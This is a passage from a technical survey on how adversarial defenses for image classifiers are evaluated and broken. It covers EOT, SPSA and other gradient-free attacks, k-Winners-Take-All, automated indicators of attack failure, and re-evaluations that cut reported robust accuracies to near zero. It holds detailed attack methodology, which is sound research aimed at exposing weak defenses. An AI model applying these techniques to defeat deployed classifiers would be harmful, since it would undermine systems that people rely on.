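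*DRIFT* (2025) tested its own random defense with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. At a limit of 8/255, accuracy fell by about 19 points in total, including 6.34 from the last doubling. If each further doubling halved the drop again, accuracy would fall by about another 6 points in total. That is a guess, but using more than 20 draws would clearly lower accuracy further.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a randomized network, under PGD with 100 steps, five restarts and five draws per step. The evaluation also included AutoAttack's random mode. Accuracy under PGD declined steadily from 79.80% at ten steps, which the paper describes as consistent with informative gradients. The decline is consistent with them, but accuracy on the Imagenette defense under standard EOT also fell steadily with more steps, from 82.34% to 71.70%,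 and was still at least 65 points too high. Repeating the test with momentum and a loss on the averaged scores would be more informative about this defense than adding steps to the same attack.

Some defenses use randomness only to make attackers average over more queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the model's scores by a random factor to confuse attackers who can see the scores but not the gradients. The paper's main test lets the attacker average up to ten queries per step, and a test in the appendix allows up to 100. The paper notes that a wider range of factors forces the attacker to use more queries. But a positive factor never changes the predicted class, so as long as the factor is positive, the defended model has exactly the same adversarial examples as the original. The defense can still increase the number of queries needed to find them, which may be worthwhile against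 an attacker who can make only a few.

The same problem also occurs outside image classification. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacks measures of how confident a model is in its answers about images. Randomized smoothing seemed to protect one such measure against perturbations computed without accounting for the smoothing. An EOT attack that accounted for it shifted the measure by up to nineteen times as much. The attack lowered the measure's score for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones to between 0.10 and 0.20, where 0.5 is chance, so the model usually appeared more confident when it was wrong.

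## Weak gradient-free attacks

A gradient-free attack doesn't need a replacement for a rounding step, a spike or a purifier, so it is a natural cross-check on a surrogate gradient. It may still find adversarial examples when the surrogate gradient points in a useless direction. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) gives this as its reason for running SPSA, which nudges all the pixels at once and compares the losses.

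A gradient-free attack is an uninformative check if it would have failed even without the defense. Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier using ZOO (zeroth-order optimization), which estimates the derivative for one pixel value at a time. The classifier's accuracy was 75% without an attack and 72% after up to 300 steps with 256 estimates each. An evaluator who saw the same three-point drop on a defended network would have learned nothing about the defense.

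### Attacks that need only scores or labels

SPSA and NES (natural evolution strategies) both estimate a gradient from the model's scores. They differ mainly in the random patterns they add to the image. SPSA changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, while NES draws each pixel's change from a bell curve. The two did equally well on the undefended classifier.

Square Attack is a random search that uses the model's scores without estimating a gradient, so misleading gradients can't affect it. It picks a random square in the image, pushes the colours inside it to the edge of the permitted range, and keeps the change if the loss goes up. The squares shrink as the attack goes on.

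Label-only attacks use the model's predicted label but not its scores. Many of them start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) instead picks a direction, measures how far the image has to move before its label changes, and then looks for a direction in which the distance is shorter. Each query shows only whether the label has changed, but a binary search with ten queries can locate the change to within a thousandth of the starting interval. RayS has no settings to tune or loss to choose, and Chen and Gu recommend it as a sanity check for models that only look robust. According to Tramèr and colleagues, label-only attacks can do as well as gradient-based ones if the evaluator runs them until they stop improving.

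Label-only attacks are also the obvious test for a defense that distorts its scores to confuse score-based attacks. If the distortion never changes which class has the highest score, as with multiplying all the scores by a positive random factor, a label-only attack gets the same labels it would get from the undefended model.

### The cost of a gradient from random directions

Let $g$ be the exact gradient, with one entry for each of $d$ pixel values, and assume for now that the loss is nearly linear over the size of the nudge. Comparing the losses on either side of the image along a direction $v$ then gives the slope in that direction, $g^\top v$. With $n$ random directions, whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, the estimate is

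$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g^\top v_i)\, v_i$$

On average $\hat g$ equals $g$, but a single estimate is much longer than $g$ because it also contains a lot of noise. To find its length, split $v$ into the part along $g$ and the $d-1$ parts at right angles to it. In the average of $(g^\top v)^2\|v\|^2$, the part along $g$ contributes $3\|g\|^2$ (the fourth moment of a standard normal number is 3) and each of the others contributes $\|g\|^2$, for a total of $(d+2)\|g\|^2$. Two different directions contribute $\|g\|^2$ to each cross term, so

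$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 = \frac{n(d+2)+n(n-1)}{n^2}\,\|g\|^2 = \frac{n+d+1}{n}\,\|g\|^2$$

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the exact gradient is therefore about

$$\cos\varphi \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}}$$

This is the EOT formula from the last section with $r=d+1$. The randomness now comes from the attack itself, and there is a lot of it because $d$ is the number of pixel values, which is $32\times 32\times 3=3{,}072$ for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The guaranteed gain in the table is again relative to a step along the exact gradient.

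| Directions per step | Cosine, CIFAR-10 | Guaranteed gain | Cosine, 224 × 224 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.08 | 0.7% |
| 8,192 | 0.85 | 73% | 0.23 | 5% |
| 20,000 | 0.93 | 87% | 0.34 | 12% |

SPSA, whose directions are vectors of plus and minus ones, gives almost the same figures. Each direction requires two queries, so an attack of 100 steps with 20,000 directions per step needs four million queries per image.

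As with the random draws in EOT, an attacker can use fewer directions per gradient estimate and take more steps instead, as long as the steps are small. PGD's sign step and Adam, the optimizer Uesato and colleagues used, both normalize the step, so they move about as far even when the estimate is mostly noise. That may be why Uesato and colleagues found that, for the same total number of queries, attacks with larger batches of directions took longer to find their first adversarial examples but were more reliable in the end.

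Against the undefended ImageNet classifier, SPSA was stronger with more directions per step, leaving 29% accuracy with 256 directions, 21% with 512, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. If the images had the usual 224 pixels per side, even 8,192 directions gave a cosine similarity of only about 0.23 between the estimated and true gradients. An undefended CIFAR-10 network was much easier to attack, with accuracy below 5% after 2,048 queries in total.

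An attacker can also reduce $d$ by changing the image in tiles instead of single pixels. Tiles of 8 × 8 pixels cut 150,528 values to 2,352. With 1,000 directions, the cosine between the estimated gradient and the part of the true gradient that the tiles can represent is about 0.55. If that part makes up 30% of the true gradient's length, the cosine with the whole gradient is 0.16, about twice the cosine from the same number of queries with single pixels. Square Attack probably benefits in a similar way, since it changes whole patches at a time.

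### Choosing the size of the probe

The derivation assumed that the loss is nearly linear between the two probes. For a smooth loss, the error in the slope shrinks with the square of the probe size $c$, which favours small probes. But if the loss has steps, a small $c$ may give the same loss at both probes, and the estimated slope is then zero.

Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended network whose final scores are rounded extremely finely. All its gradients become zero or undefined, but finite differences still work because any reasonable probe crosses many rounding steps. With coarser rounding, small probes can fail. Suppose the attacker sees the correct class's lead over its closest rival in steps of 0.1, the underlying gradient has length 5 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), and the lead is in the middle of a step, 0.05 from the nearest jump. With $c=0.001$, a probe typically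 changes the lead by 0.005, so practically every comparison returns exactly zero. With $c=0.01$, the typical change is 0.05, and about a third of the comparisons register a jump.

Making $c$ very large doesn't work either. At $c=0.3$, every pixel changes by about 77 brightness levels, so the estimate reflects the loss on very noisy images instead of those the attacker can submit.

Uesato and colleagues used a probe size of 0.01. If their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is about 2.5 brightness levels, slightly more than the limit of 2 in their ImageNet tests. Probes can exceed the limit because it applies only to the final image. The best probe size depends on the spacing of the jumps, so an evaluator who tries only one size can't tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the size was badly chosen.

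### SPSA against defenses that had passed weaker tests

Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA for up to 100 steps with 8,192 directions per step, mostly on 1,000 images, but SPSA did not break every defense in their study. The table separates the methods and gives accuracies in percent. Some figures differ from those in the original papers because Uesato and colleagues reran the earlier attacks.

| Defense | Earlier attack | Accuracy | New attack | Accuracy |
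|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | Transfer from the undefended network | 15 | SPSA | 0 |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Transfer from the undefended network | 75 | SPSA | 10 |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 21 fixed patterns | 36 | Gradients with fresh random patterns | 1 |
| Learned denoiser, ImageNet | Transfer from the undefended network | 75 | PGD through the denoiser | 0 |
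| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 47 | SPSA | 51 |

The denoiser won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks that didn't take it into account. It is an ordinary differentiable network, so its evaluators needed only PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, not a gradient-free attack.

PixelDefend is the better example of SPSA's usefulness. Its long search made exact gradients impractical to compute, but SPSA only needed to run the search and use its output. The 10% result is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues obtained with BPDA. Because the two methods are so different, this agreement makes it unlikely that either result depends on a quirk of the attack, though the implementations differed somewhat. Every query had to run the whole search, so Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images, and they suspected that an attack using more computation would find still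 more adversarial examples.

Against adversarial training, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar comparison for another adversarially trained network, with 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA with 40 steps of 8,192 directions. These failures are informative because the SPSA attacks were strong. At this batch size the cosine on CIFAR-10 is about 0.85, and the same settings had broken PixelDefend. A failure with 100 directions per step would have been much less informative.

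### k-Winners-Take-All

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) deliberately destroys a network's gradients, whereas most defenses with bad gradients got them by accident. It replaces the usual activation function, ReLU, with k-WTA, which keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If a layer outputs 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.4, and $k=2$, the next layer receives 3.0, 2.1, 0 and 0. If a slight change to the image then turns 2.1 into 2.04 and 2.0 into 2.05, the next layer's input jumps to 3.0, 0, 2.05 and 0.

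In the version with the strongest reported results, each layer kept 10% of its values. The competition covers the whole layer, so a change in one corner of the image can switch off a unit that responds to another corner. The network is linear between jumps, but Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide layer tiny changes to the image usually alter the set of winners. They also argued that BPDA would fail because it would need a smooth replacement in every layer, and the errors from these replacements would build up.

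Their tests on CIFAR-10 used several gradient attacks, but the only black-box attacks were transfer attacks. The table gives accuracies in percent at a limit of about 8/255. The last row shows the later result by Tramèr and colleagues.

| Attack | ReLU | k-WTA | ReLU, adversarially trained | k-WTA, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 89.3 | 83.5 | 78.9 |
| Best gradient attack by the designers | 0.0 | 13.1 | 43.6 | 50.7 |
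| Transfer from another architecture (VGG19) | 18.9 | 62.6 | 71.0 | 73.4 |
| Transfer from an independently trained copy | 4.8 | 71.2 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| Average over 20,000 random perturbations | – | 0 | – | 0.16 |

(Tramèr and colleagues quote the designers' claim for the adversarially trained network as 50.0%, not 50.7%.)

Athalye and colleagues had warned that a black-box attack beating a gradient attack is a sign of obfuscated gradients. Xiao and colleagues didn't find this sign, because their gradient attacks did better than their transfer attacks. But the comparison only showed which of two weak kinds of attack was stronger. The adversarially trained network kept 67.2% accuracy under the best transfer attack from a copy of itself, although its true robust accuracy was at most 0.16%.

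### Why the transfer tests missed it

A transfer attack can fail even with unlimited computing time, because the best adversarial example for the substitute network may not fool the target. This can happen even when the two networks share an architecture, since, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, networks trained from different random weights can end up with very different internal representations. They estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks usually can't refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. Both main k-WTA claims were at or below that level.

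The transfer attacks also overstated robustness by at least 18 points for the adversarially trained ReLU network, which was not designed to hide its gradients.

The test with an independently trained copy was also flawed for k-WTA, because the copy was itself a k-WTA network and the designers attacked it with PGD. The supposedly independent test therefore depended on the same broken gradients. The resulting images hardly fooled other networks. An ordinary ReLU network kept 75.5% accuracy on images computed for a k-WTA network, but only 4.8% on images computed for another ReLU network.

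Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two kinds of network have largely separate adversarial examples. A less favorable explanation is that PGD found adversarial examples by crossing jumps at random. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to succeed by chance. An example that depends on the exact position of one network's jumps is unlikely to fool a network whose jumps are elsewhere.

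*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) likewise calls the designers' transfer test weak because it wasn't adaptive. The test didn't include an attacker who has the training data and can query the defended model. Such an attacker could train a substitute to imitate the defense's outputs, and attacks on that substitute should transfer better than attacks on an unrelated network. Transfer attacks are strong when the substitute is nearly identical to the target. Tramèr and colleagues count BPDA as an example, since it attacks a version of the model that differs only in its derivatives.

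### The attack that worked, and its puzzling formula

Tramèr and colleagues plotted the correct class's lead along a random direction and found that changing the image by less than 0.1% could make the lead jump. Between jumps, it stayed roughly constant. Estimating the slope from a very small perturbation would therefore mean dividing one or two jumps by a tiny distance, which gives a huge and nearly random value. They instead used random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the largest change allowed, so that each comparison spanned many jumps.

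The text of their paper describes an attack that queries the model and estimates the gradient from finite differences. The printed formula does something else. For $M=20{,}000$ perturbations, in pairs of $\delta_j$ and $-\delta_j$, it reads (with the notation slightly simplified)

$$\frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[\nabla L(x+\delta_j)+\nabla L(x-\delta_j)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. This averages the network's own gradients at nearby points. A finite-difference estimate would subtract losses and multiply each difference by its perturbation:

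$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j$$

The average gradient and the gradient of the smoothed loss agree when the loss is smooth, but they can point in opposite directions when it has jumps. For example, let $F(u)=3\lfloor u\rfloor-u$, where $\lfloor u\rfloor$ rounds $u$ down to a whole number. The slope is −1 wherever it exists, so averaging gradients gives −1 however many points the attacker samples. But $F$ jumps up by 3 at every whole number, so overall it rises by 2 per unit. Comparing the values of $F$ at $u=1.5$ and $u=-0.5$ gives $(1.5+2.5)/2=2$, the slope of the smoothed loss.

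Later readers have interpreted the attack differently. *Beware the Black-Box* describes it as a white-box attack with an averaging technique, and treats a query-based attack as a suggestion that Tramèr and colleagues never tried. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for an attack library, describes it as using finite differences, although the name of the tutorial's code module refers to EOT. The finite-difference reading seems more likely because it fits the original paper's explanation that gradients within a plateau give no information about the jumps, and because the factor $1/\sigma$ belongs in a finite-difference formula but has no purpose in an average of gradients.

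The gradients between the jumps may still be of some use, though. Gao and colleagues broke the defense almost completely with a single gradient per step, although their 40,000 steps also gave the attack many chances to find an adversarial example by luck. The 0% and 0.16% results hold whichever formula Tramèr and colleagues used, because running the network on the altered images is enough to confirm the errors.

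If the attack did use finite differences, its 20,000 perturbations supplied only 10,000 independent directions, because each pair shares one. For a linear loss, that gives a cosine of 0.87 with the true gradient instead of 0.93, and the jumps would add more noise. One hundred steps took two million evaluations per image. The SecML-Torch tutorial tried a smaller version with 300 samples per step on five images. Accuracy was 100% under one implementation of PGD, 60% under another that kept the best image from the whole run instead of the last one, and 20% with the averaging. Five images are far too few to estimate robustness, but the example suggests that even a rough average helps.

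### When the cross-check is informative

"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" assumes that an attack with gradients must be stronger than one without. This is usually true for a smooth network, where one exact gradient gives as much information about the loss around a CIFAR-10 image as thousands of queries. It no longer holds when the gradient describes the loss only in a tiny neighbourhood of the image.

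If a gradient-free attack clearly beats a gradient attack, that is strong evidence of a bad surrogate or bad exact gradients. The evaluator should first give both attacks the same loss and enough steps, because a gradient attack can also do worse if it stops too early. The difference should also be more than a few images. Against an adversarially trained network, SPSA succeeded on an extra 0.2% of images, which could easily be luck.

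When a gradient-free attack does worse than a surrogate-gradient attack, the surrogate may be good, or both attacks may be weak. On Schmolli and colleagues' pruned spiking network, Square Attack left 36.3% accuracy, about 15 points more than their strongest ensemble of surrogates. If they had used only one badly chosen surrogate that left, say, 35% accuracy, the Square Attack result would have seemed to confirm a figure that was at least about 14 points too high.

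Adding a gradient-free attack to a bundle of attacks doesn't remove this problem. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, yet it did worse than plain EOT on randomized defenses. On such a defense, Square Attack may keep a useless change because the defense's randomness happened to favor it. To compare changes reliably, the attacker has to average several runs for each proposed change, which multiplies the number of queries again.

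## Warning signs that an attack has failed

Checking one attack against another takes time, and both can fail for the same reason. Evaluators can detect some failures more quickly from results they already have. For instance, an attack with more freedom should never do worse than one with less. If it does, the attack with more freedom has failed, however robust the defense is.

### Five signs of a bad gradient

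Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest obfuscated gradients, and warned that the list may not cover every case.

One warning sign is a single-step attack that beats an iterative one. The iterative attack could begin with the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck. But a failed attack may not show this sign, because both attacks follow the same gradient and the iterative one only has to do somewhat better than a very weak attack. *Ensemble Diversity* is a defense that trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. In its designers' tests, single-step attacks did worse than ten-step attacks, as they should. But the ten-step attacks had not converged, and the reported accuracy of 48.4% later fell to 0%.

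Another warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack, since an attacker who can see the whole model could also run the black-box attack. This happened with thermometer encoding, where a transfer attack beat the designers' own attack. The sign was absent for k-Winners-Take-All because the transfer attacks used to test it were too weak. It was also absent for ME-Net, a defense that randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. ME-Net withstood a score-based attack and a label-only attack, but both do poorly against randomized defenses. A better gradient attack later cut ME-Net's accuracy by more than half.

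An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. A limit of 0.5 is enough for this test if pixel values run from 0 to 1, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives all these grey images one label, so it gets at most 10% of CIFAR-10 right. A defense based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at this limit in its original evaluation, so the attack used there had missed adversarial examples for at least about 30% of the images. However, an attack can pass this test and still fail at the smaller limit used to measure robustness, because a gradient can be useful over large distances but useless close to the image.

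Random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit. Most defenses don't show this warning sign, even those with broken gradients, because random changes mostly cancel out. If the loss is linear and all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image matter equally, changing each value by $\epsilon$ in a random direction typically has $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1.8%, of the effect of changing them all in the right direction. The best of 100,000 random patterns reaches about 8%. Random sampling therefore succeeds only where a good attack would need less than a tenth of the permitted change.

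When random sampling succeeds, a misleading gradient may not be the reason. Tramèr and colleagues tried a few thousand random perturbations on a classifier built from generative models, and its accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 50%. They found that the classifier's randomness made it mislabel even unaltered images 5–10% of the time.

The last sign is that the attack's success rate barely rises when the perturbation limit grows. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a larger limit can only help the attacker. The designers of the error-correcting-codes defense saw accuracy fall quickly as the limit rose, and took this as "crucial evidence" that they weren't masking gradients. But even an attack that follows a poor gradient direction does better with a larger limit. At the usual limit of 0.031, the defense's accuracy turned out to be below 5%, not the reported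 57%.

### Other numbers that don't fit

Tramèr and colleagues also found problems that take some knowledge of normal results to recognize. In one evaluation, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss based on the correct class's lead in score, although the two losses usually differ by only a few points. The code omitted the sign function from PGD, so the length of each step depended on the length of the gradient. For cross-entropy, the gradient's length can be 1 when the model is unsure and below 0.00001 when it is confident.

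*Ensemble Diversity* also reported a result that is unlikely for a method that doesn't train on attacked images. Its accuracy under attack was 30.4% at a limit of 0.02, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained network. Another defense trains the network with an unusual loss, and dividing all of that network's output scores by a constant lowered its accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. As with binarized networks, rescaling the scores changes no labels, so the original attack was too weak.

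### Six indicators that a program can check

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks of this kind into software. Two of their six indicators need a formula. To see whether the loss is unstable, the program draws $s=100$ random points within a distance of 0.001 from the image and compares their losses $L_i$ with the original loss $L_0$:

$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

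The indicator fires if $V$ is at least 10%. To see whether the attack stopped too early, the program records the best loss found up to each step, $\hat L^{(i)}$, and computes how much of the total improvement came in the last ten of $n$ steps:

$$D = \frac{|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)}-\min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

It fires if $D$ is at least 1%. The table lists all six.

| Indicator | Fires when | Suggested repair |
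|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | BPDA with the identity |
| Unstable loss | $V \ge 10\%$ | EOT, or averaging over nearby points |
| Lost success | An earlier image in the attack was adversarial but the last one isn't | Return the best image |
| Unfinished | $D \ge 1\%$ | More steps or a larger step size |
| Failed transfer | The image fools the model used for the attack but not the real defense | Include every component in the attack |
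| Unlimited failure | An attack with no limit fails | A different loss |

Before running the full attack, the evaluator checks the gradient and the stability of the loss on ten images and fixes any problem. After the attack, the evaluator checks for lost success, early stopping and failed transfer. If the attack still fails without a clear reason, the evaluator runs the unlimited attack on ten images.

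Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model, so a successful attack could be recorded as a failure.

They then tested the indicators on seven defenses, using 100 images for each. They ran Auto-PGD with two losses, cross-entropy and a ratio of score differences. The accuracies below are percentages.

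| Defense | Indicators in the original evaluation | Original | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No gradient, unlimited failure | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable loss, lost success, unfinished, unlimited failure | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random image transformations | Unstable loss, lost success, unfinished | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
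| *Ensemble Diversity* | Unfinished, unlimited failure | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector based on noise | Unfinished, unlimited failure | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | No gradient, failed transfer | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Detector with a rejection class | Unfinished, unlimited failure | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Every original evaluation set off at least two indicators, and repairing the evaluations brought accuracy down to 9% or less. Relying on one loss is also risky. Cross-entropy is useless against distillation, which makes the model so confident that the gradient vanishes, and the ratio loss does badly against both detectors.

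Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defenses because earlier work had already shown their evaluations to be wrong. The results therefore show that the indicators can detect known mistakes, but give little evidence of how often they would miss a new one. The evidence on false alarms is also limited. No indicator fired for an undefended network or for an adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy.

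### What the indicators miss once a surrogate is in place

The fix for a missing gradient is BPDA with the identity, which can be a poor surrogate. After this fix, most of the indicators provide little evidence about the surrogate's quality.

The no-gradient indicator stops firing because the surrogate gradient isn't zero. The failed-transfer indicator can't fire because BPDA runs the real defense on the forward pass, so there is no separate model to transfer from. The unfinished indicator doesn't distinguish an attack that has succeeded from one that is stuck. If a bad surrogate raises the loss from 1.0 to 1.2 in the first 20 steps and no further after that, then $D=0$ and the attack looks complete.

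The unstable-loss indicator uses random points too close to the input to detect coarse rounding. In the earlier example, brightness is rounded to 16 levels, 17 steps apart. An ordinary photograph has whole-number brightness values, so every pixel is at least half a step (about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1) from the point where its rounded value changes. The indicator's random points are at most 0.001 from the photograph, so no pixel's rounded value changes.

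That leaves the unlimited attack, but it can succeed even when the surrogate is useless within the real limit. Pintor and colleagues say that the absence of a warning doesn't rule out a stronger attack, just as passing tests doesn't prove a program free of bugs.

### Simpler attacks and fewer surrogates

Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any automated tool can replace an attack designed for the particular defense. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and it only partially succeeded on two that they broke completely. They mainly advise starting with plain gradient descent and adding a technique only to solve a problem that has come up, because each addition is another possible cause of failure and makes the actual cause harder to find.

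The noise-based detector in the table above rejects an image if random noise changes the model's prediction too much, or if PGD needs too many steps to make the image adversarial. Its designers attacked it by optimizing a sum of four losses, two of which required BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues instead used ordinary PGD to create an adversarial image that the model classified with high confidence. They then searched along the straight line between this image and the original for a point that passed both checks. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector rejected no images. They concluded that BPDA is suited to losses that are "already almost differentiable" and is not a way to optimize arbitrary functions.

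Sometimes the evaluator can remove a troublesome component instead of approximating it. The error-correcting-codes defense gives each class a string of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each digit. The predicted class is the one whose string best matches the outputs. Each network ends in a sigmoid, which maps its score to a value between 0 and 1. The implementation then combines the outputs, takes the logarithm of the result, and passes it to a softmax, which undoes the logarithm by exponentiating. The cross-entropy loss then takes another logarithm.

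Tramèr and colleagues compare this to adding the function

$$g(y)=\log(\exp(y))$$

Mathematically, $g(y)=y$ and its derivative is 1, but a computer has to calculate the exponential before taking the logarithm. In standard single precision, $\exp(-110)$ is too small to represent and becomes 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The chain rule then multiplies 0 by $1/0$, so the gradient is undefined. Similarly, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 at an input of 20, so its computed slope, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, is exactly 0.

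No surrogate is needed for a function that does nothing. Tramèr and colleagues removed the extra logarithm and the sigmoids and switched to a loss based on the lead in scores, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class, and kept any adversarial image that appeared along the way. That left less than 5%. (Removing the sigmoids does change the model slightly, so this part resembles a transfer attack between two nearly identical models.)

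Other defenses can be attacked without a surrogate because every step is already differentiable. One compresses each image by keeping only the largest coefficients of a frequency transform. Its designers hadn't tried attacking the compression and the classifier together, so Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the compression in software that computes derivatives. A standard attack then had to change a median of 14.8 pixels per digit image, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

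### A loss that tracks success, and more than one optimizer

Even a perfect gradient doesn't help if a higher loss doesn't mean a better attack. One defense trains a separate detector for each class and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. But that loss can rise without changing the prediction, as it does when every detector's score rises by 1. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the other classes' scores. With the detectors set to reject 5% of normal images, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

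The defense whose results changed when its scores were divided had a similar problem. It assigns each class a target point and labels an image by the nearest one. The best score was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which makes cross-entropy very hard to optimize. An attack that moved the image's internal representation directly towards each wrong class's target point reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

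If the loss is sound, the search may still need work. For *Ensemble Diversity*, Tramèr and colleagues changed one thing at a time, at a limit of 0.01:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts | 7% |
| An attack that begins at a misclassified image | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

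The designers had used many attacks, but three were close variants of PGD and failed together. The attack that starts from a misclassified image moves towards the original image, as many label-only attacks do, so it can find adversarial examples that PGD misses.

### Three defenses tested with BPDA or averaging

The evaluations of EMPIR, Mixup Inference and ME-Net already used BPDA or averaged over random draws. They failed for different reasons, and a bad surrogate doesn't seem to have been the main reason in any of them.

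EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, two of which use heavily rounded weights and activations. Its code already included a BPDA-style surrogate for the rounding, and its designers reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at the much smaller limit of 0.031. This loss doesn't track success perfectly, because two networks are enough to win the vote. They didn't separate the effects of the new loss and the extra steps, and nothing in their account suggests that the surrogate was at fault.

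Mixup Inference blends the input with 15 random images from other classes and averages the model's scores. The designers' appendix described an attack that averages gradients across blends at every step. Their code instead ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations.

Averaging perturbations weakens an attack compared with averaging gradients. Suppose each of 15 perturbations changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ and has the right sign for 54% of pixels. On average, their mean moves a pixel by only $0.08\epsilon$ in the right direction. If the attacker instead averages the 15 gradients and then takes the sign, about 65% of signs are right (assuming equal gradient entries and normally distributed noise), and a pixel moves $0.30\epsilon$ in the right direction on average. Later steps can also build on the better gradient.

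The designers reported accuracy of about 57% under the supposedly adaptive attack and 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defense. This difference was a warning sign because it is small for an attack that takes the defense into account. When Tramèr and colleagues differentiated through the blending with new random images at every step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defense.

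The ME-Net paper used BPDA with the identity and restarted the attack several times, but didn't average over the random deletions within each step. Averaging across 40 deletions per step lowered accuracy from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% for an adversarially trained version. The same type of network reaches over 40% with ordinary adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues then found that ME-Net's output does not resemble its input, although this resemblance was the reason for using the identity. For CIFAR-10, the reconstruction hardly fills in the deleted pixels. They therefore tried differentiating the deletion exactly and using the identity only for the reconstruction, but this attack was slightly worse. Averaging probably explains this result, because if the defense keeps each pixel with the same probability, the average of many deletion patterns is a scaled-down identity, and a sign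 step ignores the scale. Differentiating the deletion exactly therefore gains little on average and adds noise from the deleted pixels.

Attacks on the classifier without any preprocessing couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, so the full defense's 15% accuracy under attack may be fairly close to its true robustness.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* is a 2024 defense that passed several of these checks. It feeds a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and predicts a class separately from many of the network's layers. An operation called CrossMax combines the predictions so that a single overconfident layer can't decide the outcome. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts from each class the highest score that any layer gives it, and returns the third-highest score for each class.

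An unlimited attack on this defense worked well. Starting from a blank image, with "cat" as the target class, it produced an image with the features of a cat. Truly robust networks often behave this way, so the result looked like good evidence that the gradients were sound.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found serious gradient masking. They plotted the loss around an image and saw sharp spikes in every direction. Fixing the random numbers made the loss surface much smoother, and averaging over many draws revealed a usable slope, though small spikes remained. A test with planted adversarial examples also suggested that the original attack was too weak.

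The defense was trained with its designers' code and attacked on 100 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations between 1.5 and 4.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Attack computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
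| The same with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
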